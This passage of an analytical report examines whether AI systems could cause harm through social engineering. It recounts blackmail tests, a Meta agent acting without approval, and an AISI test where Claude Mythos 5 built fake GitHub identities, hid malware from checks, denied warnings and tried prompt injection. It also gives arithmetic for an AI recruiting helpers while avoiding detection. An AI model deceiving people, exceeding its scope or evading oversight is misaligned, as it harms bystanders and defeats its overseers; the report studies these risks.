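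Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it had written in its reasoning that the situation was real, according to a passage from Anthropic that Willison quotes. This is some evidence against the reasonable suspicion that the models were playing along with an obvious story. But what a model writes about its situation may not show what caused its behaviour, and the model may have behaved better when it recognised a test.

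Anthropic later investigated the cause. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the safety training of the Claude 4 models had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with no practice at using tools such as email. In an unfamiliar situation, the models seem to have fallen back on what they had learned from the internet about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

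Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, in which the model resisted temptation, reduced its average misbehaviour across three tests only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on conversations in which the model advised a person with an ethical dilemma worked about as well and took much less data. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies of a test can hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test, but it misbehaved in less familiar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

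The rates from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to current models, and a low rate today is reassuring only if the developer hasn't trained the model on a very similar scenario. The 2025 rates also measure only how often a model sends a threat. The executive was fictional, so the tests couldn't show whether a real one would comply or would instead call his lawyer, confess to his wife or have an engineer disconnect the model.

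Threats are better suited to stopping someone from acting than to getting months of skilled work. The executive only had to leave the AI running, whereas a blackmailed chemist would have to work hard on something they hate for a blackmailer they have good reason to betray. The chemist could ruin the result while appearing to cooperate, and the AI would have to recognise the sabotage from a distance. Blackmail does help with secrecy, because the victim wants to hide the same facts as the blackmailer, but only as long as the victim fears exposure more than taking part in the crime.

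### Following an AI's advice

An AI that people already trust may not need pay, appeals or threats. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an internal AI agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum. According to Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, the agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval, and another employee followed it. The advice was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers had access to company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

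Meta said that the agent had only answered a question and that the employee knew it was a bot. That defence makes the incident more relevant to social engineering, because the agent needed no pretext and labelling it as an AI did not protect anybody. The employee had authority to make the change, the request came through a normal channel, and the advice looked like help with a problem that the staff wanted to solve.

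As far as anyone knows, the wrong answer was a mistake. Deliberately bad advice could look the same to the reader. Yudkowsky and Soares fear something close to this in their example of Alice, who follows an AI's instructions because that is her job. But an adviser's influence is limited. The Meta employee changed a setting, which was already part of the job, and colleagues noticed the effect within hours. If an AI advised someone to mail a package of bacteria, that person would have more reason to ask why.

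### A plan with twenty helpers

If a plan has 20 necessary tasks and relies on one person for each, and each person is 90 percent reliable independently of the others, the plan succeeds only about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). If the AI recruits two such people for every task and needs only one of them to succeed, each task gets done 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.1²), and the plan succeeds about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰).

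The spare helpers make the plan more reliable, but they double the number of people who know something about it. If each recruit has, say, a 2 percent chance of alerting somebody who can stop the plan, whether or not they do their own task, then more recruits make an alert more likely. The AI could instead recruit a second person only after the first has failed.

| How the AI recruits | People recruited | All tasks done, ignoring reports | All tasks done and nobody reports |
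|---|---|---|---|
| One person for each task | 20 | 12% | 8% |
| Two for each task from the start | 40 | 82% | 36% |
| A second person only after a failure | About 22 on average | 82% | 53% |

At this rate of reporting, spare helpers are well worth the risk. But once each person has more than about a 9 percent chance of reporting, the extra exposure from assigning two people to each task from the start outweighs the extra reliability. Defenders therefore need only a modest share of people to raise the alarm, and someone who acts on what they say.

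Checking the work matters a great deal in a large plan. Replacing helpers when they fail works better than hiring a backup for each one in advance, but only if the AI notices the failure in time to find a replacement. The AI might learn within an hour that an errand had failed if it required a photograph as proof. A failed laboratory procedure might take weeks to discover, which would give the other helpers more time to talk.

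A 90 percent success rate is also generous for strangers doing difficult work. If each person succeeds 60 percent of the time, the AI needs five people per task, or 100 in all, to get back to about an 81 percent chance of completing every task. If each person still has a 2 percent chance of making a report, the AI has about an 11 percent chance of finishing undetected.

Helpers are also unlikely to fail independently. If the AI found all its helpers on one marketplace and the marketplace closes its account, it loses the spare helpers along with the first ones. An AI could recruit through several websites and identities, but it would then need more accounts, more money and more stories to keep consistent. The same dependence can help the AI, because one good set of instructions could make every helper more reliable.

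A supporter of the strong claim can answer that the AI should use fewer helpers. With five tasks and one 90 percent reliable person for each, the plan succeeds 59 percent of the time, not counting the chance that someone reports it. An AI that does all the computer work itself, or controls automated equipment, might need no more than five helpers. It could also give routine tasks to people who are easy to replace and focus its effort on the few skilled ones.

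Spare helpers are no use when a task depends on one particular person, such as the only official who can approve a shipment. An AI would then have to find a way around the official or be far more persuasive than any system has so far proved to be.

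## The AI agent that tried to talk a programmer into accepting malware

In July 2026, an AI agent posed as several people to try to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was testing the agent's hacking skills and had not asked it to deceive anyone. The maintainer the agent tried to persuade had no connection to the test.

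Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where outsiders propose changes by submitting pull requests. A pull request shows the lines the outsider wants to add or remove and has a public discussion thread. If a maintainer approves the change, it reaches users with the next release.

An attacker who can't break into GitHub or steal a maintainer's password needs a maintainer to approve the malicious code. Getting it into a project this way is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through a product they already trust.

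### The test

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a comparison of two simulated company networks that AISI uses as hacking challenges. An agent had to break into a network and find a protected piece of data called the flag. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. AISI found none in the 44 runs with the other five models.

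These figures can't show how much more likely Mythos 5 is to behave this way. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that AISI did not establish that the two models faced the same conditions. The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used these.

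AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid social engineering. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made an agent believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but some agents broke them even with correct instructions.

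AISI stresses that the public can't get the models in this form, but that is less reassuring for Mythos 5 than it sounds. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers the model only to invited customers for defensive security work, but they get it without the filters built into its public counterpart, Fable 5.

### Thirty-four hours

The most serious run lasted 34 hours. The agent first tried to solve the challenge as intended, which was very difficult because its instructions wrongly ruled out the intended route (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). After this failed, the agent noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, and it searched GitHub for software that the machine might download.

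The agent found a project whose name matched a word from the challenge's theme. This led it to a second developer, whose email provider appeared in a list of internet addresses that machines in the network had looked up. On this evidence, the agent decided to put malware into a project that one of the two developers maintained. It expected an automatic update to carry the malware into the test network, where it could take control of a machine. Neither developer had anything to do with AISI, so the plan couldn't have solved the challenge even if the maintainer had accepted the code. But the malware could still have infected anyone who worked on the project or installed a later release.

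The agent then researched both developers. It confirmed that one email address was in use and used the times of past changes to estimate when its target would be online. Winkler and Dealy's testers had to make telephone calls at this stage in 1995, but open-source developers do much of their work in public.

Next, the agent submitted a pull request that fixed a real bug but also contained hidden malware. The fix gave the maintainer a reason to accept the change and made the agent look like an ordinary, helpful contributor. The agent also tried to keep the malware from running during automated checks, where someone might have noticed it.

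The agent got around GitHub's sign-up checks, which had blocked its first attempts to create accounts. It used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong, then thanked that supposed user from its first account. In the alleged $129 million fraud, a fake lawyer backed up a fake chief executive. In both cases, the same party controlled two sources that looked independent to the target.

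AISI says the agent also tried to reach people directly, sending messages and files through an online file-transfer service. Some were meant to persuade the recipients to run malicious code. Others contained hidden instructions for the recipients' AI coding assistants, a technique called prompt injection. This was another way to get the same code to run, though it isn't social engineering, since it doesn't depend on deceiving a person.

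Sinan Can Demir, a student who wasn't involved in the project, warned in the discussion that the code was malicious. The agent denied it, writing in one reply that Constantin quotes, "I don't think your warning is fair." It also rewrote the record of its changes to remove the evidence. According to The Hacker News, it tried three versions of the malware, replacing each one after somebody caught it. It considered continuing under a new identity, but the maintainer refused the change and closed the pull request.

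AISI wasn't watching any of this as it happened. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI and GitHub later removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had contacted. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

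The attempt failed even though the agent had a plausible identity, an apparent witness and an answer to every objection. A maintainer can examine the code itself, no matter who recommends it, while a help-desk worker asked for a new password can check only who is asking. The discussion was also public, so one suspicious reader could warn everyone else, which was help that the tax clerks who took Kevin Mitnick's calls didn't have.

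AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow because it depended on vigilant people rather than a technical barrier. This seems right about software projects in general, since many maintainers are busy volunteers whose work nobody else checks. In this case, though, people caught three versions of the malware, so the outcome didn't depend on a single lucky catch.

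### Whether the agent knew

In August, AISI said it wasn't yet certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The agent's attempt to deceive the maintainer is less alarming if it thought the maintainer was a fictional character in the exercise.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell played down the incident, saying that a system asked to hack had hacked. Others also blamed the testers more than the model. Willison wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic's first statement called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether such incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products. That is hard to believe of AISI's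 report, because the institute spends much of it admitting its own mistakes.

Mitchell's view explains why the agent looked for a way into a computer, but not why it chose a stranger's computer. AISI had asked it to attack one simulated network. A professional tester with the same job would know without being told that strangers on the internet were off limits, and would report that the challenge seemed impossible. AISI says it had assumed that models with safety training didn't need to be told either.

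By October, Anthropic was putting more of the blame on its model. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 23 October, calls the episode "a serious failure of alignment", according to Constantin. In a post from the same day, AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. In some separate technical intrusions that Anthropic disclosed, Claude models had more reason to believe they were in a simulation, because their instructions described one without internet access.

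### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the agent. They work at AISI and had access to the model's full written reasoning. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change and removed misleading words such as "persona". They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test or that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary for up to 50 steps, while another program simulated realistic responses so that nobody outside could be harmed.

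With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said correctly, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task instead of answering a question, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, but it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

This is strong evidence that the agent didn't merely lack information. It doesn't prove that the agent knowingly attacked a real person, because the answers and the attacks came from separate runs, and an answer to a direct question may not reflect what guides the model during a long task. The edited summaries also contained contradictions that the model had to resolve, and users normally state such limits in their instructions rather than in a model's notes. Järviniemi and colleagues counted preparing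 for an attack as continuing it, so not every run ended with an attempt to harm the maintainer.

When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many real programmers have such files. Another was that the project fitted the theme of the challenge, although the agent had found it by searching for that theme. It also argued that a proper exercise wouldn't depend on attacking a stranger, so this person must be part of the exercise. This argument is circular because it assumes that the exercise called for attacking this person at all.

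Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the errors. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, meaning the model seems to favour conclusions that would let it finish its task. They suspect that training rewarded such reasoning, but they couldn't check because they had little information about the model's training.

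In many of the runs where the model attacked, its reasoning didn't mention harm to real people. In others, it mentioned the danger but dismissed it. While considering whether to plant hidden instructions in a discussion, it wrote, "It's public GitHub, careful — but this is presumably staged."

The researchers also built 100 other simulated hacking challenges to see whether the behaviour was specific to this incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

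| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
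| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A model that stops only because it can't create an account may go further when creating one becomes easier, so GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. The rate for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because most of its runs reached a length limit before finishing. It still created a fake identity in 27 percent of its runs and tried to influence a human reviewer in about 6 percent.

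Anthropic's newer models did much better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The newer models may be safer, or they may only behave better when they suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell which from their results. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of its runs it correctly wrote that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

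The maintainers in these experiments were simulated, so the results measure how often models try to attack but not how often they would succeed in deceiving real people. AISI has shared the transcripts with METR, an evaluation group, for independent review.

### An attempt at the middle claim

This incident is the closest on record to demonstrating the middle claim. Nobody steered the agent during the run or told it to deceive people. It picked its target, invented the identities, wrote the messages and answered objections. The maintainer didn't know about the test and had both good reason and the power to refuse. The agent failed to persuade him, so the case shows that an agent can choose social engineering unprompted, but not that it works.

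One refusal is weak evidence about how often such an attack would succeed. The agent picked this project because two names happened to match, then stayed with it for most of two days. An attacker who cared only about spreading malware could try hundreds of projects and look for maintainers who were tired, inexperienced or eager for help. Some would probably accept a working bug fix without reading every line.

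### The patient version

Human attackers had apparently already got past such a barrier with XZ Utils. XZ Utils is a small set of file-compression programs that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, maintained it for years, almost alone and without pay.

In late 2021, a contributor calling himself Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements. In spring 2022, other accounts with almost no history complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand the project over to someone with more time. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that this was an unpaid hobby, and he mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a larger role. Over the following months, Jia Tan became a co-maintainer who could approve changes and publish releases.

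In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor. It would have let anyone with the right secret key run commands on affected computers through the program administrators use to log in remotely. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that his logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but very few of the stable versions that most companies use.

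The attackers therefore fully deceived the maintainer but mostly failed to exploit the deception. Mythos 5 used some of the same methods, including useful code, invented supporters and pressure on a volunteer. The largest difference was that Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust, whereas the agent put malware in its first contribution. By the time the XZ backdoor appeared, the attacker had the power to approve changes and didn't have to talk anyone into accepting it.

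The pressure also differed. The accounts that wrote to Collin asked him to accept help, a request that seemed reasonable and addressed a real problem in his life. He could have checked any single improvement from Jia Tan and found it sound. The agent's second account instead vouched for a particular piece of code, so anyone who read the code could see that the claim was false.

A more patient agent might have submitted clean fixes first. The agent in AISI's test had no reason to, because it was trying to get a flag by the end of the run and was unlikely to still be working on the problem two years later. Its haste is therefore only weak evidence that AI agents can't carry out a long deception. An AI can also make useful contributions with much less effort than whoever wrote Jia Tan's code, so an attacker with a coding agent could build a reputation in many projects at once.

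The attacker would still have to keep each identity consistent for years and hope that no maintainer connected them. Trust may also become harder to earn this way. In 2022, a steady supply of good fixes was persuasive partly because it took somebody hundreds of hours to produce. Once maintainers know that an agent can produce the same fixes in an afternoon, they have less reason to see them as a sign of commitment. Some already refuse code unless a human who understands it is involved, as Matplotlib's maintainers did with MJ Rathbun.

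## When deceiving people is easier than breaking into machines

The claim that an AI could work through people instead of hacking depends partly on how hard hacking is. An AI that could get into most computers for a few hundred dollars would have little reason to spend weeks winning an employee's trust, unless it wanted something a computer couldn't provide. Skill at hacking doesn't make an AI worse at deceiving people, though, and it might still be able to do great harm through deception alone.

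### Comparing the two routes

An attacker can estimate what each route is worth with a simple formula:

*expected gain = (chance of success × value of success) − cost of trying − (chance of exposure × cost of exposure)*

Exposure means somebody notices the attempt and acts on it. A criminal might lose some fake accounts and a server, or go to prison, while an AI might be shut down.

Suppose a criminal group wants a company's customer records, which it could sell for $100,000. (All figures in this example are invented.) Exposure would cost the group $40,000. Breaking into the company's systems would take an expert several weeks and cost $15,000. It would have a 25 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of exposure. Phoning employees would cost $2,000 and have a 30 percent chance of success, but it would also have a 40 percent chance of exposure, because any employee might report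 the call.

- Technical intrusion: (0.25 × $100,000) − $15,000 − (0.10 × $40,000) = $6,000
- Deception: (0.30 × $100,000) − $2,000 − (0.40 × $40,000) = $12,000

The group should start phoning. Each row of the table changes one figure and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Gain from intrusion | Gain from deception | Intrusion becomes better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6,000 | $12,000 | – |
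| Intrusion costs $1,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 | It costs less than $9,000 |
| Deception succeeds 10% of the time | $6,000 | −$8,000 | Deception succeeds less than 24% of the time |
| Deception leads to exposure 60% of the time | $6,000 | $4,000 | The chance of exposure is above 55% |
| Exposure costs $80,000 | $2,000 | −$4,000 | Exposure costs more than $60,000 |
| The records are worth $500,000 | $106,000 | $132,000 | Never |

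A bigger prize favours whichever route is more likely to work, so it doesn't change the group's choice. Cheap AI labour could change it, because most of the cost of the intrusion is an expert's time. An AI that replaced the expert could save the group up to $15,000, while one that made all the phone calls for free would save only $2,000. AI has less room to cut the cost of deception because deception was already cheap. Kevin Mitnick, for example, got source code out of Motorola on his way home from work.

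Exposure matters most to an attacker with a lot to lose. In this example, neither route is worth trying once exposure would cost more than $100,000. An AI that its developer could still switch off might have that much to lose, and would then do better to wait or look for a method less likely to be detected.

The formula assumes that both routes give an attacker the same access, but a clerk's password may give much less than a flaw in the main server. It also treats the choice as final, although a group that fails on the phone can try hacking the next day. Real attackers also rarely know the probabilities, so it is worth looking at what they have actually done.

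### How attackers get in

Two annual reports track how intrusions begin. The telecoms company Verizon compiles one of them, the *Data Breach Investigations Report*, from cases that many organisations contribute. Verizon (2026) found that 31 percent of breaches started with an attacker exploiting a software flaw. The share was 20 percent a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Stolen credentials had been the most common way in since the report began 19 years earlier, but they fell to 13 percent, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*.

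Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates intrusions for its clients, found a very similar figure in its own cases. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers 2025 investigations in which the company could tell how the attacker first got in. The last column of the table is an interpretation of Mandiant's definitions.

| Way in | Share | Did the attacker deceive someone? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a catalogued software flaw | 32% | No |
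| Voice phishing | 11% | Yes |
| Access that another group had already gained | 10% | Unknown |
| Stolen credentials, for example from password-stealing malware or a leak | 9% | Sometimes, at an earlier stage |
| Malicious advertisements and compromised websites | 8% | Sometimes |
| Email phishing | 6% | Yes |
| Insiders | 6% | Usually |
| Access through another organisation | 5% | Unknown |
| Other | 13% | Sometimes |

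Most of the insiders were North Korean IT workers, who typically get remote jobs under false names, so they deceived the company when it hired them. Mandiant also found criminals bribing employees for their passwords, which needs no deception.

Attackers therefore deceived somebody in between 17 and 68 percent of these cases. The range is wide because investigators classify an intrusion by its first known step. If a criminal logs in with a password that malware collected months earlier, the investigator may never learn whether the owner had been tricked into installing the malware.

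Verizon's report also gives a larger figure for breaches involving a "human element," a category that covers much more than deception. The figure was 62 percent in the 2026 edition, according to eSecurity Planet. People often quote it as proof that deception is the main way in. DomainTools, a security company, reproduces the breakdown from the 2025 edition: 32 percent for credential abuse, 23 percent for social actions such as phishing, 14 percent for errors and 7 percent for interaction with malware, with some overlap between categories. An employee who emails a spreadsheet to the wrong customer, for example, has made an error without being deceived.

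Neither report measures how often each method works. If criminals scan a million servers for a known flaw and phone a thousand help desks, the scans could cause more breaches even if each call is far more likely to succeed. The reports also count each breach once, whether the criminals stole a mailing list or a fortune.

The type of target matters too. SecurityWeek reports Mandiant's separate figures for attacks on cloud services, where a company's data and programs run on a provider's computers. Voice phishing was the most common way in, at 23 percent, while exploits accounted for only 6 percent. This is probably partly because a cloud provider can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, so an attacker usually needs a valid login, which employees can be tricked into giving. However, two groups that specialise in phone calls, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider, were behind much of the voice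 phishing, so the figures might look quite different if they had preferred another method.

Over the same period, email phishing fell from 14 to 6 percent of Mandiant's cases. Mandiant had refined its categories to separate live conversation from messages, which may explain part of the drop. The company also notes that automated defences are much worse at stopping a live caller than a mass email.

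The attacks behind these figures happened before the best current models existed. Verizon's cases date from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Mandiant says attackers increasingly used AI in 2025, but it doesn't consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches. So software flaws had become the most common way for attackers to get in before AI was good at finding them.

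### Lapsus$

Lapsus$ was a loose group of hackers, several of them teenagers, who broke into dozens of well-known companies and government agencies between late 2021 and late 2022. Their victims included Microsoft, Nvidia and the login company Okta. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, consulted nearly 40 organisations and individuals for its unusually thorough account of the group, *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023).

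The board said Lapsus$ and similar groups had "a special talent for social engineering". They persuaded employees to let them in and used SIM swaps to intercept login codes. They also bought working passwords from criminals who collect them. The board found that Lapsus$ didn't use new zero-days, which are flaws that a program's maker doesn't yet know about. Duo, which sells login security, says in its summary of the review that the group exploited known flaws in a few incidents.

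The group bribed employees and contractors to help it, and CPO Magazine reports that it paid up to $20,000 a week for access that it used in SIM swapping. Corrupt insiders can charge a lot because they risk their jobs and possibly prison, but an employee who is deceived doesn't have to be paid.

Lapsus$ shows that people with modest technical skills could get into some of the best-defended companies in the world. It's weaker evidence about what a highly skilled hacker would do, because its members may have relied on deception partly for lack of alternatives. Getting a zero-day used to take rare expertise or enough money to buy one.

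The group also had little to fear from exposure. The board noted that juveniles can face lighter penalties, and that Lapsus$ sometimes seemed to want only attention. It stole source code and demanded payment, but rarely followed up on the demands. Police eventually arrested several members. An attacker who enjoys publicity can accept the risk of phoning people who may report the call. That risk would be much more serious for an AI that needed to stay hidden for months.

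Some organisations kept the group out, particularly those that checked logins with an app or a physical token instead of a text message, or that quickly spotted suspicious account activity. Their staff may have been just as easy to deceive, but the attackers gained less by deceiving them.

### Hacking by AI at the end of 2026

AI has since made technical skill much easier to get. AISI measures this skill in AI models with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks like those in its July test. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

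In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder test. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The Last Ones had a weak route for models to find, but AISI deliberately planted no such route in Zero Energy.

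OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though more time or different instructions might have helped.

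The result also supports OpenAI's assessment of its models. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

At $168 per success, technical intrusion would be far cheaper than the $1,000 in the example above, and the $20,000 that Lapsus$ paid for one week of access would buy about 119 attempts. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test's conditions were favourable. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking in the public version. The $168 is a good estimate of the cost of trying, but the network had automatic defences and no security team, so the test couldn't show how often a defender would catch the model.

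AISI also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no passwords, but they started like an attacker who already had a foothold inside the company. Attackers often use social engineering to get that foothold, so the models may have skipped the step where deceiving a person would have helped most. AISI plans to test break-ins from outside separately in the next version.

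Zero Energy had no real users either, and the models had no internet access, so they couldn't have phoned a help desk or written to an employee. The test shows that they could manage without anyone's cooperation, but not whether they would have chosen to hack machines or deceive people if they could have done either.

AISI considers the results a minimum estimate of what the models can do. A real company also has more computers, more forgotten accounts and more mistakes for an attacker to find, although its network would take longer to search.

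These models can still fail against real software. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, set models objectives on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none of the "elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14 and 17 percent in each of the first three categories. For GPT-6 Astra, a target as difficult as the elite challenges might therefore still be easier to enter by deceiving an employee.

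### Four intrusions into real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real companies' systems during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, with the safeguards off.

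In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company with a similar name for its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts, realised they were real and stopped. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. The model needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. To buy a phone number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen outside systems then installed the package. One of them leaked credentials,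 which the model used to get into a security company's database.

Unlike the agent in AISI's July test, the model never had to persuade anyone in conversation. Publishing on PyPI requires no maintainer's approval. The package misrepresented itself, so anyone who chose to install it was deceived, but nobody was if a program installed it automatically. Getting a phone number seems to have been the hardest part of the attack. That has little to do with hacking, and a human accomplice could have quickly supplied one.

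These incidents are stronger evidence than a simulation would be that models can enter real systems, but they don't show that models can enter well-protected ones. Google, OpenAI and Meta had similar incidents in the summer, and Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most of these cases the models used basic methods, such as trying exposed credentials. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. Most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking, though, so the search is weak evidence of how often a model would attack if asked.

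Criminals are using such agents as well. On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap models. The agency added that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The agents were finding existing weaknesses faster, and many companies had left theirs unfixed for years.

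### Will hackers still need to deceive anyone?

Cheap hacking could make deception unnecessary for getting into computers. In the invented example, the criminal group switched to intrusion once its cost fell below $9,000. AISI's result suggests that an attempt may already cost far less for anyone with an unrestricted leading model. Criminals generally don't have one, since OpenAI limits how much the public version helps with hacking, but they may soon have something similar. In 2025 tests, open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking. AISI later found that the gap had narrowed, but warned that open-weight models might not match the most recent jumps in ability.

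Yet the same skill helps software makers find their own mistakes. If they fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, intrusion becomes less likely to work and employees become the easiest way in again. In the example, with intrusion at $1,000 and deception unchanged, the group would return to deceiving employees by phone once intrusion's chance of success fell from 25 percent to below 17 percent.

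There are signs that this is happening. In early November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Large software companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported the rise in AI-assisted attacks, so the calm may have been temporary.

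A published fix protects only the organisations that install it. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) says that organisations became slower at fixing known flaws while attackers exploited more of them. Tenable sells software for managing such flaws, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion is plausible. A hospital can't restart its equipment every time a supplier issues an update, and some old devices never get updates. A fix can even help attackers at first, because they may find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

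Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to favour attackers for now, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. A criminal can let an agent experiment on a victim's network without caring much if a server crashes, but a company that gave a defensive agent the same freedom could shut down its own business.

Both predictions are probably right, but about different targets. Organisations that install updates late, or run their own neglected servers, will be easy to hack, so an attacker won't need to talk to their staff. Attackers are more likely to phone the staff of organisations whose software is kept up to date by a competent provider. Mandiant's cloud figures already fit this pattern. This pattern also suggests that successful patching could lead to more social engineering against companies, even if employees became no easier to deceive.

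However, good patching removes the alternative to deception without making deception more profitable. In the example, an attacker who can't exploit the software and can deceive people at most 18 percent of the time would lose money on the phone calls too, and would do better to choose another company.

### The Binance theft

Attackers often don't choose between the routes. On 29 October 2026, thieves stole $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. They deceived employees to get into the company's computers, then used those computers to reach the money. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters report based on the exchange's own account, gives the sequence:

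- In June, an employee who worked on the exchange's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that someone had tampered with. Binance later replaced the computer and changed the credentials.
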